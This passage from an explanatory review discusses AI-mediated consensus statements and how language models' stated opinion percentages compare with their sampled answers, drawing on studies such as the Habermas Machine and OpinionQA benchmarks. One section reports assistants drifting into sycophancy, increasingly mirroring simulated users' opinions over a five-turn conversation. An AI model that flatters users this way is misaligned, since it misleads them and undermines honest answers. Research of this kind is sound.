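To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. The mediators received training and earned a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the Habermas Machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators weren't professionals, and this experiment had no round of critiques. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, but they still received stronger endorsements after the researchers adjusted for length.

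In three experiments with 1,692 people, participants preferred the statement revised after the critiques to the original 64–68% of the time. People might value a statement more because they worked on it, so another experiment compared revisions that used the critiques with revisions that ignored them. Participants ranked the revisions that used the critiques higher.

The process also changed some people's minds. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement in a group as the share of members on the larger side minus the share on the smaller, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. This figure rose by about eight points on average. In one experiment, the share of groups with all members on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. No such change occurred among 372 people who only read and rated one another's opinions. But groups that preferred their human mediator's statement converged similarly,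 so the mediation itself may matter more than the AI.

### Critiques from the minority

Tessler and colleagues used text embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, to see whose views the statements reflected. They placed each opinion and each group statement on a line between agreeing and disagreeing with the proposal. The minority made up 29% of a group on average, and its opinions had a proportional weight of 0.29 in the original statements. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36.

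This measure is fairly rough, since people's positions on the line correlated at only 0.64 with the positions they reported. Outside raters also saw no difference in whether the machine's and the human mediators' statements included the minority view, though they thought the machine's captured the majority view better.

Chooi and colleagues object that these weights are only averages, and that the Schulze method guarantees a minority nothing in any particular group. Suppose a group of five splits three to two, and each member ranks their own side's statement first, a compromise second and the other side's statement last. The majority's statement beats each alternative by three votes to two, even if all five members would have accepted the compromise. If one member of the majority ranked the compromise first, the compromise would win.

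The Habermas Machine therefore doesn't directly maximize cross-group approval. It relies on members of the majority liking the compromise enough to rank it first, which evidently happens fairly often but isn't guaranteed. Chooi and colleagues propose choosing the statement by the proportional veto described earlier. In their tests, the Schulze method sometimes chose statements that a coalition should have been able to block, but the voters were personas simulated by ChatGPT.

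### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

In 2024, Konya and colleagues worked with peacebuilders on two sides of a war, who had much more at stake than groups of five British strangers discussing the voting age. The peacebuilders belonged to three groups: Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. Each group first held its own dialogue about its values and what it would not accept from the other side. About 120 people then took part in a joint dialogue.

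The researchers selected participants' statements that had high support in every group, and used the Community Notes formula to select others. The language model then merged the selected statements. No model predicted or filled in any of the final votes on the merged statements.

The joint dialogue produced five demands to world leaders:

| Demand | Lowest agreement in any group | Ranking score |
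|---|---|---|
| Immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages | 92% | 0.88 |
| Recognition of both sides' trauma | 90% | 0.27 |
| International fund for a long-term solution | 93% | 0.33 |
| Role for civil society in peace talks | 94% | 0.29 |
| Global coalition to help rebuild Gaza | 93% | 0.31 |

Konya and colleagues withheld the separate figures for each side so that nobody could use them to stir up division. Each percentage is therefore a minimum for all three groups. Another five statements, addressed to people in the region, had minimums of 84% to 96%. The participants were committed peacebuilders who chose to take part, and the general public on either side would probably agree much less.

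The ranking score gives a demand one point for each first place, half a point for each second place, a third for each third place and so on, then averages the points with equal weight for each group. The ceasefire could score 0.88 only if about three quarters or more of the participants ranked it first, because any lower rank earned at most half a point. The other four demands together were therefore the first choice of about a quarter of participants at most, yet three of them had slightly higher minimum agreement than the ceasefire.

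Ranking the statements by minimum agreement would put the role for civil society first, though one or two people could account for its lead. A model that matched participants' first choices would produce the demand for a ceasefire at least three quarters of the time. The difference is clearer among the five statements for people in the region. The call to end the occupation and the expansion of settlements had the lowest minimum agreement, 84%, but came second when participants ranked the statements. Recognizing both peoples' right to self-determination had the highest minimum agreement, 96%, but came fourth.

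### First choices and acceptable options

A constructed example makes it easier to see how an opinion-matching score would treat a consensus statement. Suppose a school asks 100 parents about phones. It records each parent's first choice and, separately, every option that parent could accept:

| Option | First choice | Acceptable to all parents | Acceptable to the 55 who want a ban | Acceptable to the 40 who want no limits |
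|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban phones all day | 55 | 55 | 55 (100%) | 0 |
| Allow phones at lunch only | 5 | 81 | 44 (80%) | 32 (80%) |
| No limits | 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 (100%) |

A system that looks for consensus would recommend allowing phones at lunch, which 80% of each camp accept. Each of the other two options has no support in one camp.

As a report of what parents want, the same statement is wrong about 95 of them. Its total variation distance from their first choices is 0.95, compared with 0.45 for a statement in favor of the all-day ban. If the three options form a scale, the ban statement also has the better Wasserstein score, 0.575 compared with 0.525. The statement is what the school asked for, but anyone who read it as a summary of opinion would wrongly think that most parents wanted phones at lunch.

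A rough calculation from the published weights, not a result of the study, suggests that the Habermas Machine's critique round may produce a small reversal of the same kind. If 71% of a group is at one end of a line and 29% at the other, a statement that gives the minority a weight of 0.29 is 29% of the way from the majority to the minority, and its Wasserstein score is 0.59. Raising the weight to 0.36 lowers the score to 0.56, although people preferred the revised statements about two times in three. Stating only the majority's position would score 0.71.

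However, a compromise that few people would choose at first can become more popular. When Tessler and colleagues asked participants at the end of a round what best expressed their view, participants chose the final group statement about two thirds of the time and their own original opinion the other third. A poll taken after the discussion could therefore match the statement better than one taken before it. In a later test with 200 people representative of the UK population, the share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit didn't change. A tester would have to decide whether the statement should match the earlier or later poll.

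### Agents that vote for people

Some newer systems use models to stand in for the participants as well as to write the statements. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where an AI agent interviews a user, then writes opinions, proposes consensus statements and ranks them on the user's behalf. The site applies the Schulze method to these rankings to pick the winning statement. Users can correct their agent, but only 8 of the 91 who submitted an opinion through one of the site's own agents ever revised an opinion.

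These agents don't seem to represent their users very well. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users began with the same phrase. Opinions were more varied when the agent had first interviewed the user on the topic. If agents write similar opinions for users who disagree, a statement can win broad approval among the agents without bridging any disagreement among the people.

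*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) builds agents from the legislative records of Swiss lawmakers and has agents from the same party deliberate. It examines whether the agents' joint statements cover more of the views within a party than the party's official communications do. Finding out whether the lawmakers themselves would approve of the statements would require asking them.

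Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a statement from the same opinions, using ten of the site's discussions. Two language models judged how well each statement represented the agents and, on a scale from 1 to 5, how easily a policymaker could act on it. The judges compared each statement with one from a simple prompt, so a representation score above 50% means that it did better than the simple prompt's statement:

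| Method | Represents the agents (GPT / Claude as judge) | Easy to act on (GPT / Claude as judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents write and rank statements | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| One model, told to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |

Low and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off, because naming an actor or a deadline takes a position that some agents won't endorse. But the evidence depends a lot on which model is the judge. GPT rated the statement from a prompt asking for specifics as much less representative than the one from the simple prompt, while Claude rated it as much more representative and nearly as good as the one the agents chose. With ten discussions and no human raters, the size of any trade-off is very uncertain.

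### Does approval reward vagueness?

This trade-off is one version of a problem many people suspect with cross-group approval, that the easiest way to please both sides is to say something vague. Konya and colleagues write that people on different sides agree more easily on bland or abstract statements than on specific ones, so a method that selects only for agreement may favor the bland ones. *Agora* (2026), which describes a tool for teaching people to find consensus, addresses this problem in its scoring rules, which give "the wage should be fair" as an example of a statement that may get high support but deserves a low score for quality.

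The most direct test so far doesn't support the suspicion. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* counts a statement as ambiguous if people disagree about what it implies in particular cases. Raters judge whether the statement permits each case. If x is the average judgement for a case, from 0 for "no" to 1 for "yes", the ambiguity for that case is 4x(1 − x). This is 1 if the raters are evenly split, 0.36 if 90% of them say yes, and 0 if they all agree. The statement's score is the average over many cases.

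The study applied this measure to four Polis discussions, one about ride-hailing in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria. The approval score was the lower of the two opinion groups' agreement rates. The correlation between ambiguity and approval was close to zero or negative in all four discussions, although the researchers had expected ambiguous statements to do better. No discussion showed a stable positive relation at any of the participation thresholds they tried.

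They also examined statements the Habermas Machine had written on eight topics for groups that initially disagreed. When statements were more ambiguous, fewer people strongly agreed with them and more people slightly agreed or were neutral, but the share who disagreed hardly changed. Ambiguity thus seemed to make supporters less enthusiastic without reducing opposition.

The peacebuilders' demands also support this conclusion, though a handful of statements is limited evidence. One concrete demand, a ceasefire with the release of all hostages, had at least 92% agreement in every group.

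People cast the votes, but language models generated the cases and rated ambiguity. On 20 university speech policies, the models' ambiguity scores correlated at 0.48 with human raters' scores, and nobody has made the same check for the Polis or Habermas Machine statements. Measurement error tends to pull correlations towards zero, so a real relation in either direction could be stronger than the study found. The analysis also didn't adjust for statement length, extreme language or quirks of translation.

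A statement can also be bland without being ambiguous. "The minimum wage should not be abolished" is clear, and in many places most people on both sides of a debate about raising the minimum wage would agree with it. It would score high on approval and low on ambiguity without addressing whether to raise the wage.

The statements people submitted to Polis also don't show what a model would write if developers trained it to maximize approval, because the model could find bland statements that few participants would bother to submit. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, a follow-up essay about the Habermas Machine, suggests that optimizing for endorsement in large groups might lead to "short, bland statements that say little of substance". The informative statements in the original experiments came from groups of about five.

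### Disagreement behind a shared text

A clear and specific consensus statement can still hide disagreement. Bakker and colleagues warn that someone could present such a statement as unanimous, or use it to justify otherwise unwarranted actions. In one of their examples, three people were asked about speed limits. One wanted lower limits to reduce pollution and deaths, another wanted some of the limits in built-up areas lowered, and the third thought they were mostly fine. The generated statement began, "We believe that speed limits are currently appropriate." It also included calls for stricter enforcement and more education about pollution, but a reader couldn't tell that anyone had wanted lower limits.

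Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement doesn't need to express a single view, and that people may endorse it because they consider the process fair. Some participants may well have done so. But the endorsement question was whether they personally agreed with the statement, so their answers can't show how many were approving of the process instead. If many were, high approval would be even weaker evidence of their opinions on the issue.

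The follow-up essay's stronger reply is that common ground can include a clear account of what remains in dispute. A statement could read "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y" and set the agenda for a later vote or negotiation. This would answer much of the objection, provided users ask for such statements. Selecting only for endorsement does not specifically reward mentioning Y, and a statement might get more endorsement by leaving it out.

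Another criticism is that a good statement can't replace the conversation that usually produces it. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the experiment's statistics but argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments never spoke to one another. The follow-up essay concedes that this lack of conversation leaves little room for trust and empathy to develop, though it also frees people from social pressure.

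Organisers could make disagreement harder to hide by publishing the members' positions on the original question next to the group's statement. The Habermas Machine experiments collected these positions before and after each session. In the experiment where unanimity rose to 38.6%, publishing them would have shown that about three in five groups were still not unanimous, even though each had a joint statement.

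## Models that describe a division of opinion instead of acting it out

When a group publishes its members' positions next to its joint statement, readers get both a text that the two sides accept and a count of who thinks what. A language model can also supply both if users ask for them separately. It can state percentages when asked how the public divides, and give a balanced answer when asked to discuss the issue. One model can therefore do well on both opinion matching and cross-group approval, because each score then applies to a different output.

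### One question, three distributions

Researchers get a model's opinion distribution by reading its answer probabilities, by sampling its answers repeatedly, or by asking it to state the percentages. Suppose a survey asks whether the voting age should fall to 16, and the public is deeply divided. An invented model might produce these results:

| | Strongly favor | Favor | Oppose | Strongly oppose | Wasserstein score | Total variation distance |
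|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% | | |
| Answer probabilities | 5% | 80% | 12% | 3% | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| 20 sampled answers | 0% | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| Stated percentages | 35% | 20% | 15% | 30% | 0.93 | 0.15 |

The answer probabilities come from the option letters, as in OpinionQA. The sampled answers come from 20 separate conversations at a temperature of 0.7. The most likely result is 19 "favor" answers and one "oppose". For the stated percentages, the tester asks once what share of the public would pick each option, and the model writes four numbers.

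The first two methods measure the model's own answers, while stated percentages measure its estimate of what other people think. A model can estimate this accurately even if its own answers hardly vary, just as a pollster with firm opinions can predict an election.

### Better at describing than at simulating

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared such methods on three datasets. The first contained 100 contentious survey questions from OpinionQA. The second contained 100 questions on which countries strongly disagree, taken from GlobalOpinionQA, which draws on two international surveys. For the third, 346 people rated how likely they were to read books from a list of 235. The models had to match how particular groups answered, such as Democrats, women or the people of one country. The prompt named the group and,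 in some cases, also gave the group's real answers to other questions.

Instead of sampling in separate conversations, Meister and colleagues had each model write 30 answers in a single reply, as a string of letters. This is probably easier, because the model can take its earlier letters into account. The average total variation distances from the groups' real answers were:

| Model | Stated percentages | 30 answers in one reply | Answer probabilities |
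|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Every model described the groups more accurately than it simulated them. The answer probabilities were less accurate than an even spread over the options, which would have missed by 0.363. Some of the gap between the first two columns is due to chance, since even 30 draws from a group's true distribution would miss it by 0.115 on average.

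The method also changes the order of the models. GPT-4 beats GPT-3.5 Turbo on stated percentages but loses to it on answer probabilities. Claude Opus comes first when it states percentages and fourth when it writes out 30 answers.

The OpenAI models' probabilities were off largely because they were too concentrated. When Meister and colleagues flattened them by adjusting the temperature, GPT-4's distance fell to 0.273 and GPT-3.5 Turbo's to 0.296, which put GPT-4 ahead again. Llama's distance barely changed.

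Crowd workers did the same task for the OpinionQA and book questions. Their estimates were 0.250 away from the real answers, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's stated percentages and 0.259 for GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Meister and colleagues don't find this very encouraging, because people are poor judges of what the other party thinks and basing social science on their guesses would be highly questionable.

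The gap is wider when each answer comes from a separate conversation. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer 1 half the time and 5 half the time on a five-point scale, as the matching model does when two equal camps hold opposite extremes. In 200 calls, it answered 1 every time. It avoided 2, 3 and 4, as instructed, but otherwise behaved like the one-sided model. Raising the temperature wouldn't have helped much with such failures. For some targets, the model favored one option so strongly that recovering a 70–30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, well above the maximum setting of 2.

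GPT-4o described targets like these almost perfectly, but that was an easy test because the researchers had given it the percentages. Their test on 100 OpinionQA questions is more informative. The percentages GPT-4o stated were a total variation distance of 0.22 from the public's answers. When it answered as 100 different people, each with a short demographic profile, the distance was 0.46. In a check on 20 of the questions, 57% of person-question pairs produced the same answer in all 50 calls. Using the profiles of people who had actually answered each question didn't help.

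*BehaviorBench* also found that stated distributions tended to be more accurate than simulated ones, but models trained on human behavior can reverse this pattern. Centaur-70B, which was trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, ranked second on simulated distributions and last on stated ones, so the gap seems to depend on training.

### When the two methods disagree on the top answer

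A model's stated percentages can be accurate but still be a poor guide to what it would answer. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) call the stated percentages a model's "knowledge distribution" and its answer probabilities its "behavior distribution". They had three open models answer World Values Survey questions as a typical respondent from each of 66 countries and regions, then compared the two distributions with each other and with people's answers.

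| Model | Wasserstein score, stated percentages | Wasserstein score, answer probabilities | Questions with the same top option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.875 | 0.765 | 64.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.865 | 0.804 | 62.5% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.843 | 0.779 | 60.5% |

Stated percentages matched people better for all three models, but on an average of 37% of the questions, the option with the highest stated percentage wasn't the one the model was most likely to choose. The invented model in the first table has the same problem. It gives "Strongly favor" the highest stated percentage, 35%, but would choose that option only 5% of the time.

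The advantage of stated percentages lay in their shape. Neither method was clearly better at identifying the most popular answer. But people's answers had an average entropy of 0.77, on a scale where 1 means an even spread, while the models' stated percentages had 0.83 to 0.87 and their answer probabilities only 0.17 to 0.51. (The models' entropy figures come from prompts that named no country.)

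Stated percentages were thus a little too evenly spread, which can give a model a higher score than it deserves. OLMo's stated percentages scored 0.888 for Mongolia, its second-highest score for any country or region, although its training data contained almost no Mongolian text. An even spread would have scored 0.863 for Mongolia and 0.800 for the United States. In the example about the voting age, an even spread scores 0.90 even though it misses the division completely. GPT-5's high score on this survey also came from stated percentages, so it may be inflated in the same way.

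Liu and colleagues propose combining the two distributions:

w × answer probabilities + (1 − w) × stated percentages

They choose the weight w to keep the combined distribution close to the stated percentages, with a penalty if its top option differs from the model's most likely answer. With w at 0.2, the invented model's combined distribution is about 29%, 32%, 14% and 25%. "Favor" now has the largest share, as it does in the answer probabilities, but the total variation distance from the public's answers rises from 0.15 to 0.26.

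The loss of accuracy was smaller in their tests, which covered six models and the three datasets that Meister and colleagues used. The top option agreed with the answer probabilities 95.6% of the time, up from 71.6% for stated percentages alone, but the average distance from people's answers rose from 0.288 to 0.338.

A tester calculates this combination afterwards. The model never produces it, so the combination can improve a report about the model without making the model a better simulator. The "behavior" is also just the choice of a letter, and the same model may do something else in conversation.

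### A survey answer and a conversation

With the two equal camps at opposite ends of a five-point scale, a model could state the 50–50 split exactly and get a matching score of 1. In conversation, it could give a balanced answer, which both sides in PARETO rated only slightly below an answer that argued their own case. If forced to pick an option, the same model could choose option 1 every time, which would get a matching score of 0.5 and no approval from the people at 5.

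A tester who took the matching score from the percentages and the approval score from the conversation would rank this model highly on both. That is an achievement, and for many users it is more useful than answers that vary at random. But the conflict between the matching and consensus models arises when both scores apply to the same answers, and the tester has avoided it by setting two separate tasks.

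A single reply could also reflect the split in opinion and appeal to both sides, by saying that about half the public favors a lower voting age and half opposes it, then giving each side's reasons. Such a reply might also correct a weakness of balanced answers, which can make a small minority look as large as its opponents. None of these studies asked people on each side whether they would approve of such a reply. Supporters of an unpopular view may dislike reading that only 20% of the public agrees with them.

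### Forced choices and open answers

Early political tests of chatbots mostly ruled out balanced answers. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, reviewed 12 studies that used the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire with 62 propositions and four possible answers to each, none of them neutral. Ten of the studies prompted models to pick one of the four.

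When Röttger and colleagues showed ten models the same options without requiring a choice, even the most compliant model failed to pick one about a quarter of the time, and four never picked one. In a sample of 100 replies that didn't pick an option, 63 gave arguments for both sides, 22 gave arguments for one side and only 6 were refusals to answer. The test would have counted all 100 as invalid.

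The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 and a Mistral model to express opinions in free text, such as a blog post. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 propositions in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in free text. Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model shifted from disagreement to agreement on any proposition. These results show that a forced choice can be unstable, but the free-text prompts also required a clear stance, so the experiment did not compare forced choices with balanced replies.

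These models are now old, but newer work supports the distinction. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, had the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B continue 84 sentence openings, many of them political. The base model's continuation of "Abortion access in America should be" described access as a right. The tuned model's continuation described the topic as complex and sensitive and began listing arguments for and against. Tam suggests that the left-leaning bias earlier studies found in models may come partly from the forced-choice format, though results from one small model aren't enough to establish that.

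Letting models give neutral answers also changes the results. In a different 2026 paper, *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues asked 24 models to compare pairs of values, such as truthfulness and privacy. When the models could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends", they did so in 48% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the model. For one large Llama model, the correlation between its ranking of values and its forced choices in concrete dilemmas rose from about 0.2 to 0.7 when these neutral answers were left out. But when models could also stay neutral in the dilemmas, many did it so often that the correlation fell to around zero or below.

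A neutral category has its own problems. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of the Swedish election, sorts models' texts into five levels of support, with "neutral/ambivalent" in the middle and refusals recorded separately. Anyone who calculated a Wasserstein score from those levels would treat a balanced text as the midpoint. If opinion were split equally between the two ends of the scale, that text would score the same as a one-sided text.

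A model can average near the center without being balanced. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the Political Compass Test to eight models in 14 languages, varying the wording, format and order of the options. They point out that a model that guesses at random, or always picks the first option, lands in the center once its results are averaged over the orders. Asking the models for free text before they chose an option also shifted their positions.

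Balance can disappear as a conversation goes on. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) ran five-turn conversations in Brazilian Portuguese between 13 assistants and simulated users on 38 topics. Some users asked for the assistant's opinion with growing insistence, while others argued their side without asking. The typical assistant ended up mirroring the user on 50% of topics when asked for its opinion and on 79% when the user argued instead.

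If real users have the same effect, approval of a first reply could be a poor guide to a whole conversation. An assistant that gradually comes to agree with each user might please them all without writing anything that both camps accept. But another model played the users and a third judged the replies, so the rates could differ with people.

### Replies that must sound like one person

A researcher who tests a questionnaire on simulated respondents can't use a balanced answer, because each respondent has to choose. Stated percentages aren't enough either if the researcher needs to know how one person's answers relate to each other. One remedy Meister and colleagues mention is to feed the stated percentages into a separate random sampler. In the example about the voting age, a program would assign "strongly favor" to 35% of the simulated people, and the model could then write each person's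 reply.

This turns a description of the division back into an approximate matching model and restores the conflict with approval. That conflict doesn't matter in a survey test, where nobody needs to like the simulated respondents, but it would matter if the same system answered questions from the public.

Drawing each answer separately also loses the links between one person's answers. If half of all people say yes to two questions and the other half say no to both, independent draws give half the simulated people one yes and one no, a combination no real person gave. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) warns that these links can be lost even when every simulated person has a detailed profile, because the profile doesn't explain everything that links the answers.

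Jang and colleagues tried to get more varied answers from the model by changing the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the profile in the prompt. On the OpinionQA questions, this reduced the distance between the model's answers and the public's from 0.46 to 0.36, still well above the 0.22 for stated percentages. The differences between simulated Democrats and Republicans also moved closer to the real ones, so the added variation wasn't just noise.

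Simulated people can also be caricatures. Meister and colleagues prompted models to answer as Democrats and asked whether they would read a book. The models answered "very unlikely" 13% of the time, compared with 33% for real Democrats. Showing the models real answers to similar questions made the gap much smaller.

### Decisions that need one answer

Some tasks require a model to choose a side, even if it could describe how opinion is divided. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) had nine leading models vote on 48 real Swiss referenda, and their votes were closest to the recommendations of two centrist parties. In a separate test, 66 models answered 75 policy questions, and their answers agreed most with politicians on the left. A model's answers to general questions may therefore be a poor guide to how it would decide a specific case.

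If a model must vote yes or no and each camp accepts only its own side's vote, no vote can satisfy both camps.

Other decisions allow a compromise. For example, an AI agent that manages a shared budget might be able to fund part of a project that one camp wants in full and the other wants to cancel. If both camps would accept partial funding, the agent can choose that, although it may be nobody's first choice, or it can pick one camp's preferred option at random. The agent still has to decide between these, even if it can describe the disagreement perfectly.
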